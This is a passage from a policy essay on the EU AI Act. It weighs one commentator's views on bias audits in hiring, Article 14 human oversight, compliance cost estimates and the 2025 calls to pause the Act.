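This seems right, and a company that has never documented its systems would benefit most. Applicants, journalists and researchers can also check a statement, whereas the Act's technical file goes only to the authorities.

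Whether a provider writes the technical file or the public statement first matters more now than it did in 2021, when the Act was a draft. Annex IV sets out what the technical file must contain, so a provider that starts with the file can write the statement from it in a few weeks. If it starts with the statement, it will have to go back for the test records, version histories and risk assessments it left out for the general reader.

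## Does he think AI regulation is worth its cost?

Gordon appears to think some AI regulation is worth its cost. In two short essays from 2022, he welcomed laws that make companies check their AI for bias and objected to any rule that would require human involvement in every automated decision. He gave no figure for the cost of either, and he wrote both essays before the EU finalized the Act's text.

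### Bias as evidence

A tool that sorts CVs learns from an employer's past decisions. If the employer favoured men, the tool will probably favour them too, and anyone who tests it can measure the difference. In his December 2022 essay on bias, Gordon argues that managers can't dismiss such a measurement as the work of "a few bad apples". The measurement also reaches the technical and managerial elite, who can act on it. He accepts that bias won't always be high on their agenda, so he counts on new laws to keep them focused on it through the threat of bad publicity and regulatory action.

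His main example of AI bringing old prejudice to light is Amazon, which withdrew a recruitment algorithm after it marked women down against men with equivalent CVs. Some of his other examples are weaker. Google's software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and some cancer-detection tools work less well on certain skin colours, but those failures probably come more from gaps in the training images than from anyone's past decisions. The Act's data rules cover both past prejudice and gaps in the data.

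Gordon also gives a commercial reason to look for bias. A quality-control camera trained without enough pictures of broken parts will miss broken parts. On this view, a company should pay for some of the checking whatever the law requires.

The New York law that Gordon welcomed requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not all have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Even so, few managers faced the public evidence that Gordon was counting on.

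The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, which leaves employers and suppliers less room to exempt themselves. But the provider's test results go into a file for the authorities, so the Act relies more on official inspection than on the threat of public embarrassment.

Companies may also use Gordon's argument as a reason to carry on as before. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* describes research by Elisabeth Kelan on how 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers talked about AI in hiring. Kelan found that they moved between two positions, both of which ended up supporting continued adoption. One was "techno-optimism", the belief that AI can expose or reduce the bias in human hiring. Gordon's view is similar, though he adds a legal threat, and applicants benefit from exposing a bias only if someone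 then corrects it.

### The same standard for people

Gordon extends the argument to human decision-makers in two 2021 letters to the *Financial Times*. The April letter was a response to John Thornhill's column on AI bias. Best Practice AI summarises the letter as saying that human bias encoded in data "forces an uncomfortable reckoning". The December letter, headlined "Humans and machines should both up their game", is about how people set a higher standard for AI than for interviewers. Gordon therefore seems to want better interviewers, not a lower standard for software.

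The Act covers only the software. An employer that drops its CV-ranking tool and gives the applications back to a recruiter is no longer covered by the Act. EU equality law still forbids the recruiter from discriminating, but nobody has to test the recruiter for bias before they review applications.

This is a drawback if the software is fairer than the person it replaces. In one field experiment on hiring, an AI tool scored women and applicants from under-represented racial minorities higher than human evaluators did. It was also substantially better at predicting applicants' later success in finding work. If the Act makes such tools more expensive, some employers may go back to human evaluators even where the software does better.

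There is still a good reason to test software more strictly than human recruiters. A prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants they assess, but a supplier can sell the same flawed model to hundreds of employers.

### Seat belts and red flags

Gordon makes his main objection to regulation in *Remember that guy with a red flag* (Gordon, 2022), which compares AI with the early motor car. He posted it under his own name on 23 March 2022, so its authorship is clearer than that of the explainability essay from the same day. The title refers to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone carrying a red flag to walk in front of a motorised vehicle.

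Cars kill more than 700,000 people a year by Gordon's figure, but he thinks the societies that embraced them made a good bargain. He expects people to adapt to AI as they did to cars, by choice or under pressure. The terms on which AI spreads will therefore shape the lives of people's children and grandchildren, and governments are setting those terms now. He wants AI's equivalents of seat belts, speed limits, catalytic converters and clear road signs, but not of the man who walked ahead of early cars with a flag, who "somewhat undermine[s] the very point of the new technology". He thinks "some current regulators" are proposing the equivalent of that man when they imply that every algorithm needs a human in the loop. He doesn't name those regulators or mention the EU.

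The comparison suggests asking whether a rule's cost is fixed or grows with use. A seat belt adds a fixed amount to the price of a car and doesn't slow it down, while a flag-bearer has to be paid for every journey and holds the car to walking pace. Most of a provider's duties under the Act resemble the seat belt, because the provider can document and test a design and then sell it many times. Human oversight is most likely to resemble the flag-bearer, since its cost could rise with every decision.

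### What Article 14 requires

Gordon's objection doesn't fit the Act. Article 14 requires human oversight only of high-risk systems, so software that recommends films, for example, needs no overseer. The Commission's draft, which had been public for 11 months when he wrote, had the same limit.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop it. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For a CV-ranking tool, it might be enough that a trained recruiter can open the low-ranked applications, change the order and switch the ranking off.

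The Act does contain one rule that resembles the red flag. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule is expensive by design because a false match could lead to an innocent person being stopped or detained.

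The Commission's cost estimate also suggests that it didn't expect a person to examine every decision. The explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal estimated that oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If staff time costs €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, or 36 seconds per applicant for an employer with 20,000 applicants a year.

That is affordable, but it may not be much use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight required of them. He also warned that nominal oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate. Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much, but awareness may not be enough for a recruiter with 36 seconds. A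 recruiter who read every application properly would catch more mistakes, but the employer would then lose most of the saving it bought the tool for. This is a better objection to human oversight than Gordon's, and it applies to the Act as adopted.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the Act's cost date from 2021 and concern the draft. The Commission assumed a high-risk system worth about €170,000. Its figures for such a system were:

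| Cost | Who pays | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Provider | €6,000–7,000 |
| Verifying compliance | Provider | €3,000–7,500 |
| Human oversight | User | €5,000–8,000 a year |

The provider's two costs total €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5–9% of the system's value. The estimate depends on how much of the work a company already does. Renda and colleagues (2021), whose study supported the Commission's impact assessment, estimated about €29,000, or 17% of the system's value, for a company that did none of that work.

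The same study estimated a much higher cost for a new quality management system, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A company with ten high-risk products could spread the set-up cost across them, at €19,300 to €33,000 per product. A start-up with one product would have to pay the full amount, which could be more than the €170,000 its product is worth. A company that already has a suitable system, as many makers of medical devices do, would pay far less.

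The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to estimate that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. It also calculated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit.

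Some of the researchers behind the original study objected, pointing out that the 17% applied only to companies starting from nothing and that most AI systems would not be high-risk. They were right about the total, so the €31 billion is a poor guide to the Act's cost. The figure for the small business is harder to dismiss, because the cost of a quality management system is the greatest burden for companies that have never had one.

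None of these estimates includes the later duties for general-purpose models or the simpler procedures that the Digital Omnibus gives smaller companies. Nobody can check them against experience yet, because the high-risk duties haven't started. Gordon's camera example supports the lower figures, since a company that would test its data anyway shouldn't count the whole bill as a cost of regulation. His essays are less helpful to a small supplier that has to build a management system from scratch.

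### Europe's competitiveness

Gordon is not known to have said himself whether regulation is holding Europe back. His two 2025 letters to the *Financial Times* seem to be about other subjects.

Guests on Gordon and Evgeniou's podcast disagree about regulation. According to the show notes, Cristina Caffarra attributes Europe's dependence on American technology to fragmentation, weak risk capital and complacency. She thinks rules for the big platforms have absorbed political energy that should have gone into building European companies. She wants European governments and businesses to buy more from European suppliers, raising those suppliers' market share from under 20% to 30–40%. Jeff McMillan, the chief AI officer of the bank Morgan Stanley, believes that heavily regulated industries have an advantage in AI. The journalist Karen Hao complains that lobbying by big technology companies has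 weakened regulation. The notes don't record which of these views Gordon prefers.

Other commentators are just as divided. The economist Luis Garicano, a guest on Epoch AI's *Not so simple macroeconomics of AI*, is deeply concerned about the EU's response to AI, and part of the episode covers "Europe's AI regulation problem". An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) calls the campaign against the Act a "red herring" and blames the ordinary bureaucracy that start-ups meet when they expand across the single market. Tech Policy Press' *Can the EU's Dual Strategy of Regulation and Investment Redefine AI Leadership* argues that sweeping deregulation would itself be costly, because companies that build on or use other companies' models would face more legal uncertainty and liability.

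A more specific complaint is that the Act overlaps with other EU laws. Graux and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Parliament of how the Act interacts with other digital legislation, point to duplicated impact assessments. For example, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants may have to assess the effect on fundamental rights under the Act and the risks to personal data under the GDPR. The Act lets the bank build on its GDPR assessment, but its lawyers still have to work out what each assessment must cover. A single form for both would remove the duplication without repealing the Act.

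### The call for a pause

In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. The Commission refused within days. Civil society organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi, urged it to hold firm and not to sacrifice fundamental rights for the sake of simplification.

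In *Asimov's assertions on AI were never more relevant*, a letter to the *Financial Times*, Abramova (2025) accepted that the executives' worries about competitiveness were valid. But Abramova, who teaches at London Business School, called the idea that regulation is inherently obstructive "misguided", given what AI could do to jobs and civil liberties.

The Digital Omnibus later gave the executives part of what they wanted by postponing the high-risk duties, but it left those for general-purpose models on schedule. Gordon is not known to have taken a side. His motor-car essay gives no support to dropping the rules, but it gives some to a short delay, since he asked for clear road signs as well as seat belts, and the technical standards that should tell companies how to comply are still mostly unfinished.
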